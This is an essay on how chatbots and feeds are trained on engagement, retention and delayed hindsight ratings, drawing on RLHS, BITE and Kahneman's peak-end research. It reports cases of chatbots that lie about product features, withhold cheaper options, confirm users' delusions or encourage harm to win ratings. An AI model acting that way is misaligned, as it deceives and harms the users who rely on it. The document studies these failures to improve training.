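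The model is theoretical, with no supporting data. It assumes that content does not change during a session, that users do not form habits, and that the reflective self can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth. The last assumption protects the user, who quits the app as soon as visits stop being worthwhile. Someone who underestimated the app's pull would keep returning even when visits left them worse off. The reflective self also knows only what the user knows, so if the user has false beliefs, its wishes can differ from the user's reflective interest.

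### What platforms can learn by asking

Milli and colleagues note that platforms observe stated preferences so rarely that engagement remains the main target for ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the small amount of survey data to determine when the plentiful engagement data can be trusted. If changes that increase engagement tend to lower survey ratings, the platform should rely on engagement less.

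The model also allows for subtler tests. A platform could ask people to rate a session when it ends and plot the ratings against its length. Once sessions are long enough, their value rises with length if q is greater than p and falls if p is greater than q. A rating that climbs with length and then falls suggests valuable content that people find hard to stop watching. The platform could also ask people how long they meant to stay and compare this with how long they did. In the example above, a user at p = 0.9 would report wanting 10 items and having watched 19.

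Training the system to minimize such regret would be a mistake, because people who never open the app have none. In the example where value and moreishness rise together, even the best feed for the user leads to about two unwanted items per visit.

Design changes can also help show, without a survey, whether people value the time they spend on a platform. If a platform inserts a suggested break and many people leave at once, they were probably staying on impulse. If users start to switch on break reminders as engagement rises, they are probably getting less out of the time. Such an experiment works like a stated preference because it gives people a moment to decide. But the designer cannot tell from the data alone how a break affects people, and has to make an assumption about it.

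Surveys fail when people are satisfied with something false. YouTube says some viewers report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, which it does not want to recommend. It pays evaluators, trained with public guidelines, to judge whether videos are inaccurate, misleading or harmful, and trains a model on their judgments to demote such videos. In 2019 this cut the time Americans spent watching such videos, when recommended from channels they did not subscribe to, by 70%. YouTube chose to disregard some viewers' satisfaction, and something similar would be needed for the Claude users whose delusions the assistant confirmed, though their claims are much harder to check.

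### Chatbots trained on engagement

Thumbs-up ratings and clicks seem quite different. A person clicks before seeing the item, so a click does not show that they thought it was good, while a rating is an explicit judgment of something they have read. This difference mattered in Milli and colleagues' audit, where asking people about political tweets gave the opposite result from measuring engagement. But companies that run chatbots collect both kinds of signal and can train on either.

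In 2023, Chai Research trained reward models on what its users did, because paid raters were slow and expensive. Its app offered chatbots that played friends, mentors or fictional characters, and the company claimed millions of daily users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. One reward model counted a reply as engaging if the user kept talking after it. Others predicted whether the user would press the button for a new reply, and whether they would give the reply a high star rating. The chatbot, a six-billion-parameter model tuned on novels, wrote four replies to each message, and the reward model chose the one to send.

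The researchers tested the resulting chatbot on new users for 30 days. The table gives the change relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

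Training for longer conversations increased conversation length the most and retention the least. Training to predict when people would press the button for a new reply, which resembles a thumbs-down, brought more people back a month later but hardly lengthened their conversations. The two retention figures each have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, and their ranges do not overlap. So a signal closer to an explicit judgment was a better predictor of whether people would return than conversation length was.

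The star ratings were less useful. About 84% of rated replies got the maximum of four stars, so only the lower ratings were very informative. A reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while one trained to predict three or more stars lengthened them by 9.8%.

Irvine and colleagues assume that users who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often, and they treat this as the goal of a social chatbot. They did not measure whether users were better off. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, so conversation length also depended on things unrelated to what the chatbot said. The preprint has placeholders where some results should be, so its smaller figures deserve some caution. It still shows that training chatbots for engagement was practical with modest models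 and ordinary app data, and that it worked by the company's own measures.

Conversation length is a worse guide to value for a general assistant than for an entertainment app. Someone who asks how to fix a leaking tap will leave after one reply if the answer is complete, but will ask again if it is vague. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the vague assistant has a higher q and a lower v, so its conversations are longer but worth less.

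Chatbots also differ from feeds because they can generate content instead of selecting it. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the comparison between a platform and a party host fails because no host can engineer chips precisely to maximise how many a guest eats. A platform comes close to this by choosing from an enormous supply of posts, and a chatbot can write the post itself, for one person and in response to what they have just said. In Williams and colleagues' simulated experiment, a model tailored its behaviour closely enough to encourage harm only among the 2% of users who rewarded it. However, nobody has to write for an algorithm to reach a chatbot's users, which removes the pressure that made Facebook's publishers angrier.

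OpenAI trained its April 2025 update partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the update then did well in an A/B test that counted return visits. Even a model that was trained entirely on careful judgments can be released because it does well on an engagement measure.

### Whether people come back

A company could answer much of this criticism by rewarding an assistant for whether people still use it months later. This seems a simple fix for the short-sightedness that Denton and colleagues criticise.

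In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to visit an app, and the impulsive self prolongs the visit. A decision to return is therefore better evidence of what a person values than an extra hour on the app. Milli and colleagues describe a 2024 recommender design by Arpit Agarwal and colleagues that uses the timing of return visits to estimate people's deeper preferences. YouTube found that when it demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, which many viewers disliked, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with leaving them alone.

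But people return whenever a visit is worth more than the alternative, even if it is worth far less than it could be. In the example above, the user comes back just as reliably at p = 0.9, for a net value of 1, as at p = 0, for a net value of 10. Differences in people's other options would give the platform some warning. At p = 0, anyone whose other options are worth less than 2 per item will visit, but at p = 0.9, everyone whose options are worth more than about 1.05 leaves. The remaining users would watch almost twice as much while the total number of users fell. The platform has to look at both figures, since average session length alone would hide the problem.

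This warning disappears if users have few alternatives or misjudge the downsides of a visit. Habit could also keep people coming back after visits stop being worthwhile, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that their model leaves out habit formation. On Facebook in 2018, the number of daily users mostly rose while many users said their feeds were getting worse. People may have stayed because their friends were there. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who were induced to stop using social media appeared no less happy afterwards, and some appeared happier. At least some of them would presumably have kept using it otherwise.

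Long-run retention is thus still a measure of engagement, taken over more days. It reflects harms that people notice and can escape by leaving, but not harms they don't notice, such as the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured. A system that learns from months of behaviour may also earn more reward by changing what people want, which a system rewarded one answer at a time has less opportunity to do. The effect of OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction therefore depends on how the company measures satisfaction. If it infers satisfaction from how often people return, a chatbot that people find hard to give up will score well.

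## Asking for the rating after the outcome is known

Whether a user returns is weak evidence of how a piece of advice turned out. Developers can find out directly by asking users once they know the outcome. Some Claude users gave this feedback unprompted when they came back to complain about messages Claude had written for them. A hindsight rating is a judgment made with the outcome in view, and developers can collect one by waiting for the real consequences or by simulating them.

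In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Kaiqu Liang and four colleagues at Princeton University trained chatbots on ratings from a simulated customer who had already learned whether a purchase met their needs. The Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper in July 2026.

### How an answer can distort its own rating

Liang's team assume that the value of advice depends on what the person does with it. They define the person's utility as a sum over the steps that follow the conversation:

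U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

Here r is how well things go at each step by the person's own preferences, γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and N is the horizon. Expected utility depends on two things: the true state of the world, such as what a television can do, and the person's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what they buy. The researchers then define two values that differ only in where the beliefs about the world come from:

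- The foresight value is the utility the person expects, given what they now believe about the world.
- The hindsight value is the utility expected by a separate world model, a system that predicts how events will unfold.

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by leading someone to a better purchase, or by making them expect more from a bad one. Only a better purchase raises the hindsight value, as long as the world model's beliefs do not depend on what the chatbot said. To ensure this, the researchers suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

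The difference shows in one of their test conversations, where a customer wants the cheapest television that plays 3D films. The customer sees only the prices, while the chatbot also sees the features.

| Television | Price | Plays 3D films |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,807 | Yes |
| B | $1,475 | Yes |
| C | $953 | Not specified |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that all three played 3D films, and the customer chose C. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that C's listing did not specify this and that B was the cheaper of the other two, so the customer chose B.

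The researchers score each purchase by a fixed rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that fails the requirement scores −1. Any other purchase scores the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid. If C turns out not to play 3D films, B scores 1,475/1,475 = 1, A scores 1,475/1,807 ≈ 0.82, and C scores −1.

A customer who believes the false claim would rank the two conversations the other way round. They think a suitable television costs $953, so C scores 1 and B only 953/1,475 ≈ 0.65. If they rate the conversations straight away, they will prefer the one that misled them.

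The customer can prefer C without being certain that it plays 3D films. If c is their confidence that it does, C is worth 2c − 1 and B is worth about 1 − 0.35c, so C looks better once c passes roughly 0.85. A confident sentence from the chatbot may be enough to raise c above that. The hindsight value uses the world model's probability instead of c. If that probability is 0.5, C is worth 0 and B about 0.82, whatever the chatbot said.

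Liang's team point out that this works even if the world model is inaccurate, because the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort beliefs it cannot influence. This protects against persuasion, but errors in the world model can still affect training. If the world model wrongly put the probability at 0.95, C would be worth 0.90 and B 0.66, and training would teach the chatbot to steer people towards C. Rating a single outcome can also reward luck. If C did play 3D films, a customer who bought it because of a baseless claim would have made the best purchase.

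### Choice, outcome, rating

The researchers built three advice tasks, about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each option has a price and eight features, and each feature is present, absent or unspecified. They trained two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as the chatbots. No human rated anything during training. A larger Meta model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings, in this order:

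1. The simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops that sell the same three products.
2. After each conversation it reasons about what it has heard, then buys one product or none.
3. It learns the outcome. With partial hindsight, it finds out whether the product it bought has the feature it needed. With oracle hindsight, it gets the full information.
4. It says which shop's service was more satisfactory.

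The chatbot then trains on these choices with ordinary methods, either through a reward model or directly. For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on choices the customer made without step 3. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training and another 1,000 for validation.

In the simulated shop, training Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback through a reward model produced average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. Customers would have done much better to buy nothing. Partial hindsight raised true utility to 0.18, a large improvement but still much closer to the score for buying nothing than to the score for the best purchase. When the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, true utility was 0.12, so a crude simulator gave most of the benefit.

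The shopping-trained models also behaved differently on other tests. On a benchmark of made-up facts, the original Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 on average, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.43 and the hindsight version 0.50. The differences in sycophancy were small. The original model's answers shifted with the user's stated preferences at a rate of 0.685, compared with 0.700 for the immediate-feedback version and 0.667 for the hindsight version.

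### The test on human shoppers

Liang's team then recruited 200 Americans through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each of ten shopping scenarios had 20 participants, half using a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half using one trained on partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature or the price before deciding. They rated the chatbot, and buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers counted returns as regret.

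| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the two chatbots on immediate satisfaction would have seen almost no difference between them. But immediate ratings rose with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, while the researchers found no significant relationship among people who used the other one. So hindsight training made people's first impressions more informative, probably because the chatbot misled them less.

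The test's design strongly favors the method. Participants spent about five minutes shopping for an imaginary product, to meet a need that the researchers had given them. They then learned a single fact about the outcome, the one a dishonest chatbot was most likely to have got wrong. When that fact exposed a false claim, participants were almost certain to give a lower rating. The results are good evidence that hindsight discourages lies about things a buyer will soon discover. They are much weaker evidence about advice on a quarrel or a career, where the outcome is open to interpretation and people may change their minds about what they wanted.

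The simulated judge is another reason for caution. To check it, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model preferred the same shop as the majority every time. Ten cases are too few to rule out frequent disagreement, since a judge that agreed with the majority three-quarters of the time would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). People in this check also chose between shops after the conversations, apparently without seeing an outcome, so the check does not show that the model reacts to outcomes as people would.

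### What a buyer still cannot see

The paper reports a case in which hindsight training taught a chatbot to withhold information. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A had them for $950, B had them for $770, and C's listing did not specify whether it had them. The hindsight-trained chatbot said A was the only suitable option, and the customer bought it.

The purchase scores 770/950 ≈ 0.81 under the researchers' rule. The customer overpaid by $180 but learns only that the racks adjust, so they have no reason to complain. Partial hindsight covers the product the customer bought but not the alternatives. A chatbot trained on it has less incentive to lie about the racks, but it can still fail to mention a cheaper machine. Oracle hindsight would reveal the omission, but people rarely get such complete information in real life.

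In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing further, so if a chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase, that person's second rating would not have reflected the mistake. Similarly, someone who follows advice to stay in a job does not find out how the other job would have gone. Hindsight ratings may therefore be too high for cautious advice.

### Asking real users again

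According to an early abstract of *RLHS*, the benefit is the hindsight developers gain by "simply delaying human feedback". In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, BITE, that does this with real conversations. It detects chats with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine subjects where advice often leads to action, such as travel, shopping and relationships, and asks for a rating straight afterwards.

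BITE then looks for a sign that the person has acted. If an email in their Gmail account concerns the same subject and shares enough words with the chat, the extension shows them the original exchange, asks whether it influenced their decision and invites them to revise the rating. Someone who asked for travel suggestions would get this prompt when a booking confirmation arrived. Users can also choose to share which websites they visited in between.

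Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and the participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Among the ratings that changed, 32 of 40 for trust, 36 of 54 for relevance and all 29 for clarity went down.

Participants gave several reasons for revising their judgments. One was "100%" sure of what ChatGPT had said about a workplace policy and told colleagues about it, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another consulted several research papers after discussing a school project with the chatbot and raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy. A third noticed, while answering the repeated surveys, how affirming the chatbot tended to be, and decided not to take its praise too seriously. This person hadn't learned about an outcome, but being asked again had made them think. That may bring a judgment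 closer to their reflective interest even if it gives no information about their long-term interest.

The evidence is weak, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge. Of the five ratings they tested, only trust fell by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045). If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, at least one of the five would be significant at the 0.05 level about 23% of the time. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations. An email does not prove that the person acted on the advice, and the study did not measure whether the advice had worked. The researchers also mention hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one could have predicted it. For example, someone disappointed by a hotel may decide that the recommendation had always looked doubtful.

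BITE collects ratings but does not train on them. Training on them would need a different method from the one in *RLHS*, where a simulated customer can visit two shops, see how both purchases turn out and compare them. A real person takes only one holiday, so a developer gets one score for one answer and has to use a method that can learn from unpaired ratings, as Williams and colleagues did with thumbs-up data.

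### Correction or noise

If a person changes their rating two days later, the later one isn't necessarily more correct. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's answers change when nothing has happened in between. They asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, based on eight features, including life years gained, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Each session had 60 choices, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order so that people would not recognise the repeats.

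The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people departed from their own usual answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. This is enough to make people appear to revise their answers often. Someone who departs from their usual answer at random one time in five will give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), without having changed their mind.

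Some of the movement did look like a real change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and the models from different sessions agreed slightly less as the time between them grew. About half the participants, those whose repeated answers were most consistent, came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and stopped reading the other features. The choices look the same in both cases, but a developer should follow the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second.

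Another group of 153 people were inconsistent on repeated cases and kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. A model trained on their early choices got worse at predicting later ones in three of the four tests. A developer might wait until such people's views settle, or show them their inconsistencies and ask what they think. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers cannot tell legitimate change from noise using choices alone, and also need people's reasons.

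Unlike a purchase that fails, the kidney choices have no outcome. When a customer learns that a television can't play 3D films, the later rating is clearly better informed. Later ratings of advice about values and relationships are harder to interpret, because they may reflect new facts, more thought, a different mood or a wish to justify what one has done.

BITE could separate some of these with a comparison group. If the researchers asked some people to rate a conversation again before anything relevant had happened, any extra change among people who re-rated after the outcome would show the effect of experience. Without this group, even changes that mostly went in one direction would be hard to interpret. If most first ratings were near the top of the five-point scale, for example, random changes would mostly be downward.

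### Who answers later

Money is probably not the main obstacle to delayed ratings. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid each participant $40 to $100, or about $4.50 to $11 per conversation rated twice, which is within the range Lambert gives for ordinary preference data. A thousand users would produce 10,000 such ratings in a little over two weeks at the rate BITE collected them, and the largest chatbot companies have hundreds of millions of users.

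The harder problem is that many people do not answer the second time, and those who do may be unusual. Of the 1,227 people who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks, 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, and got answers from 439 of them about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. A company that asked only its current users would have missed that quarter, who may have had the most complaints about the product. Researchers can adjust for people who drop out, as these researchers did, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about why they left.

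Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, faced this problem at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash. The natural measure of success would be users' scores on a standard depression questionnaire, but they say they cannot collect enough of these for training because the questionnaire burdens users and many drop out. They used return visits instead, reasoning that people must come back to benefit and that those who use Ash more tend to improve more. That correlation may also arise because people who are getting better are more inclined to keep using it.

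### Which answer deserves the credit

Even a perfectly reliable later rating has to be traced back to something the assistant did, which reinforcement learning researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI companies offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being, using delayed measures such as regret and progress towards goals. They warn that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the time horizon grows, so training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful.

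One reply in a long conversation barely changes the chance that someone comes back next week. Zhu and colleagues measured how serious this problem is by training a model to predict whether users would return days later and using it to choose between candidate replies. The typical advantage of the chosen reply was 0.010, compared with 0.140 when they scored replies on a weighted mix of more immediate signals, such as whether the user agreed, showed appreciation or gained an insight.

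The more immediate signals had the same problem as in-the-moment ratings. In simulated conversations, rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that came from rewarding a mix of 26 signals. Replies chosen for signs of rapport also drew shorter messages with fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues attributed to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. They addressed this by balancing the 26 signals against one another, and a chatbot trained on the balanced mix raised long-term retention in a trial with real users. So a developer aiming for a long-term result may still have to train mostly on immediate reactions.

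Other events also affect the outcome before people rate the conversation. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), researchers tested a single chatbot session for people distressed by the end of a relationship. A month later, distress had fallen by an average of 9.84 points among those who used the chatbot and by 7.26 in the control group. A user with the average improvement who credited the chatbot with all of it would overestimate its effect almost fourfold. When people are asked also matters, because the chatbot's advantage was larger after a week than after a month.

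Patients in *Directional AI Advice* (2026) had access to a health chatbot until their medical appointment ended. Researchers followed them for three to six months, by which time new visits were more likely to be about unrelated conditions. The researchers found no effect on how often patients sought care, but a lasting effect on the tests patients had. They could not tell whether using the chatbot once had changed what patients asked their doctors for, or whether patients had kept using other AI tools.

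### Outcomes that take years

Liang's team prove a bound on how much a limited horizon can miss. If hindsight covers N steps, the error in comparing two assistants is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (best possible reward − worst possible reward) / (1 − γ)

The largest possible difference between two assistants is the same expression without γᴺ⁺¹, so γᴺ⁺¹ is the share of that difference that could still be unseen. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, up to 73% of the possible difference could still lie ahead after a month, and up to 2.5% after a year. Nearly everything a buyer cares about in a purchase happens within days, so the real error there is far below the bound, but much of what matters in a career change may come after the first year.

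Waiting that long is awkward for a company that replaces its models every few months. Someone who changed careers on GPT-4o's advice in the summer of 2024 might have only just become able to judge the result when OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Their rating could still help train a successor, but only one that gives advice in a similar way.

Simulating the outcome removes the wait for it. It can also help people who never recognise the harm, because they no longer have to discover the facts themselves. For example, a simulation could show a rater what happens after a user confronts an innocent neighbour over an imagined plot. But this only works if the simulator correctly treats the plot as imaginary, and its only information is the user's account.

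In the shopping task the simulator used a table of features, but no such table exists for a person deciding whether to apologise to a friend. A language model would have to invent the friend's reply, and a model that tends to side with the user might invent a friend who gives in. The designer also has to choose where the simulation stops. An honest conversation may look like a mistake that evening and a good decision a year later, so the stopping point can determine the rating. Liang's team recognise that a simple query may not capture situations with many stages, and leave simulations that adapt to the situation for future work.

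## Three meanings of utility: choosing, experiencing and remembering

People who rate advice after they know the outcome have facts they lacked before, but they also have to rely on memory, which is fallible. Psychologists therefore distinguish between what people choose, how an experience feels as it happens, and how people judge it afterwards. Much of the evidence that these can conflict comes from experiments on pain.

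In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, twice, once with each hand. The short trial lasted 60 seconds. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for 30 more, while the researchers warmed the water by about one degree without telling the students. Most students found the extra half-minute less painful but still unpleasant. They expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of them, or 69%, chose the long one, although the short one would have minimised their pain. In a second experiment, 24 of 37 people also chose the long trial.

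The students also reported their discomfort during the trials on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last half-minute of the long trial, 17 chose that trial, compared with five of the other 11. Afterwards, most students wrongly said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, though it contained all the pain of the short one and more. On average they knew which trial had lasted longer, but they made little use of this when choosing. One muttered that the choice didn't seem to make much sense.

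### Colonoscopies with a gentler ending

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) describe a similar pattern among patients having a colonoscopy at a Toronto hospital. The patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and later rated the whole procedure. That rating correlated at 0.67 with the average of the worst and last readings, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. It correlated at only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which ranged from a few minutes to more than an hour. Psychologists call this duration neglect.

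The doctors' ratings of their patients' pain followed the same pattern. Their views on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure lasted. So a paid rater reading someone else's conversation may overlook its length as easily as the person who had it.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested whether doctors could improve patients' memories of a colonoscopy by changing how it ended. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a standard procedure or an extended one, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The extra time was uncomfortable, but less painful than what came before.

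| | Standard | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Total discomfort, as patients remembered it (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The difference in remembered discomfort is statistically significant but small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The recordings also do not show that the extended group suffered more in total. Average pain multiplied by length was about 99 for the standard group and 97 for the extended group, because the added time was short and the extended group happened to report slightly less pain earlier on. The trial is therefore good evidence that a gentler ending makes people remember a procedure as less unpleasant, but the cold-water experiment is better evidence that people will choose more pain.

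Over a median of 5.3 years, the difference in return rates was not significant before adjustment. After the researchers adjusted for patients' earlier colonoscopies, the reasons for the examination and its findings, the extended group had 41% higher odds of returning, with a margin of error from 2% to 96%. If the effect is real, a few minutes of unnecessary discomfort could serve some patients' long-term interest, because repeat examinations can catch cancer.

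### Four kinds of utility

The 1997 paper by Kahneman and colleagues uses separate names for things that economists had tended to call simply "utility":

- Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Economists infer it from what people choose.
- Experienced utility is how an outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by utility in 1789. Its basic unit is instant utility, the pleasure or distress of a single moment, which people can report as it happens.
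- Remembered utility is a person's later judgment of how pleasant or unpleasant a whole episode was.
- Predicted utility is what a person believes an outcome will feel like.

The paper illustrates the difference between decision utility and experienced utility with a man who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is equally willing to use either toaster. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility for him but different experienced utility.

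Economists had argued that they could ignore experience, because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them. The cold-water students had normal memories, and most still chose the more painful trial. They picked the trial they remembered as better, so their decision utility followed their remembered utility.

People also mispredict how they will feel. In two experiments, people ate the same ice cream or low-fat yogurt, or heard the same music, repeatedly for a week, and could not predict whether they would come to like it more or less. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people often judge a lasting state by the change that leads to it. For instance, someone rating advice to resign might picture the day they resign and give little thought to the year after.

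### When moments can be added up

To say that the students chose the worse trial, we need a way to score a whole episode from its moments. Kahneman and colleagues call this score total utility. They assume that people can rank any two moments by how they feel, that people can identify a neutral point, and that the scale stays the same across episodes. They then set three main conditions:

1. Adding a neutral period to an episode does not change its total.
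2. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

Given some technical assumptions, these conditions hold exactly when the totals rank episodes in the same order as

total utility = sum over all moments of v(instant utility)

Here v is a function that never falls as feelings improve and is zero at the neutral point. It determines, for example, whether one minute at −8 is worse than two minutes at −4. If it is also true that raising two episodes by the same amount for the same length of time never changes which is better, v drops out and leaves a plain sum.

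Suppose each moment in a simplified cold-water experiment gets a score.

| Trial | Moments | Sum | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −8, −8 | −16 | −8 |
| Long | −8, −8, −4 | −20 | −6 |

The long trial has a lower total but a better score under the peak-end rule, so people will remember the worse episode as the better one. Both trials share their first two moments, so the long one has the lower total whenever v(−4) is negative, whatever the exact shape of v.

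More generally, the two measures disagree whenever an unpleasant episode gains a final moment that is less unpleasant than the one before it. The reverse can happen with pleasant episodes. Extending ratings of 8, 8 to 8, 8, 4 raises the sum from 16 to 20 but lowers the peak-end score from 8 to 6. So a user might remember a conversation less fondly because it ended with some mildly useful details.

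The third condition applies to feelings, not to the events that cause them. Whether a strenuous afternoon walk is pleasant depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer, but your feelings during the walk already reflect this. Kahneman and colleagues reject adding up fixed values for events, which would miss the effect of the morning. A reward model makes this mistake if it gives a compliment the same score however many the user has already received.

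The theory also gives early and late moments equal weight, unlike the discounted sum in *RLHS*. Kahneman and colleagues object that discounting favors actions with immediate benefits and long-term drawbacks, and critics make the same objection to in-the-moment ratings.

### How well the peak-end rule holds up

Later research supports the peak-end rule, though it does not show that the peak and the end are special. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 results, found a correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between peak-end scores and people's later judgments. Peak-end scores therefore account for about a third of the variation in those judgments. They predicted the judgments better than the first moment, the least intense moment, or whether the experience was improving or getting worse.

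The average of all the in-the-moment ratings predicted later judgments about as well as the peak-end score. In the randomised colonoscopy trial, average pain correlated with remembered discomfort at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the worst moment and 0.33 for the last few minutes. Tully and Meyvis (2016) argued that people do not inherently give endings too much weight.

Duration neglect has firmer support. Alaybek and colleagues found that duration had essentially no effect. An earlier experiment used pleasant and unpleasant film clips in versions of about 45 seconds and two minutes. After the researchers accounted for the peak and the end, clip length correlated 0.06 with ratings of the pleasant films and −0.02 with ratings of the unpleasant ones.

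Duration neglect alone is enough to produce the reversal in the cold-water example. If people remembered the plain average of the moments, the long trial would score about −6.7 and the short one −8, so the long one would still seem better. People also do not seem to learn from repetition. In a version with loud noises, participants preferred an unpleasant sound followed by four quieter seconds to the same sound without them, and this preference did not change over ten choices.

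Most of these experiments used short episodes in which people were passive and felt either pleasure or discomfort throughout. The 1997 paper describes its findings as illustrative for this reason. Chatbot users type, argue and can feel several things within ten minutes, so applying these results to their ratings involves some guesswork.

### What each training signal records

The four kinds of utility help to classify the signals that developers use to train AI assistants.

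| Signal | What the person does | Kind of utility |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of advice that nobody has followed yet | Guesses which answer will turn out better | Predicted |
| Thumbs-up after a conversation | Looks back on the conversation | Remembered |
| Hindsight rating | Looks back with knowledge of the outcome | Remembered, with added facts |
| Click, watch time or return visit | Chooses | Decision |

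The categories overlap. A rater who compares two jokes has already had the whole experience, so the rating depends on a fresh memory and involves little prediction. A thumbs-up in the middle of a conversation is closer to a report of instant utility, but it is usually a rating of the reply, and only some users press the button. A return visit is a choice, but users base it partly on their memory of earlier visits, so errors in that memory can affect it.

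None of these signals measures experience directly. Lambert and colleagues trace the ideas behind RLHF to Bentham, who thought everything in life could be weighed, and to research on animal conditioning, which gave us the term "reward". A reinforcement learning system adds up rewards over time, somewhat as Bentham would add up pleasures. But in RLHF the rewards come from people's judgments of answers, not from records of how the answers made them feel from moment to moment.

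Developers could collect ratings closer to experience by having chatbots ask users how they feel during conversations, as psychologists already do with people at intervals during the day. This might annoy users, though in several of the pain and film studies, asking for live reports had little or no effect on how people later judged the episode.

Duration neglect also weakens Kleinberg and colleagues' idea of comparing users' ratings of a session with its length. In their model, the main harm of an overlong session is the time it takes. If people ignore duration when they look back, they may give the same rating to an enjoyable 20 minutes and an equally enjoyable two hours they had meant to spend asleep.

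Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. A chatbot company already knows the length, so it would only need to ask how the conversation felt. But it would also have to count what users could have done with the time. Suppose one assistant keeps a user busy for 40 minutes at an average of +1, and another finishes the same job in 10 minutes at +3. Multiplying minutes by average rating gives totals of 40 and 30, which favours the slow assistant. If the user of the fast one spends the other 30 minutes with a friend at +2, their total for the same 40 minutes is 90.

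### Why a later judgment is not always truer

Most of the cold-water students picked the trial with more pain, even though they had been through both. People who only see a description can do better. In unpublished experiments mentioned in the 1997 paper, people who chose between hypothetical records of a long and a short trial almost always chose the short one. But when people judged such records one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule. Seeing the two records together made it obvious that the long trial contained everything in the short one plus extra pain.

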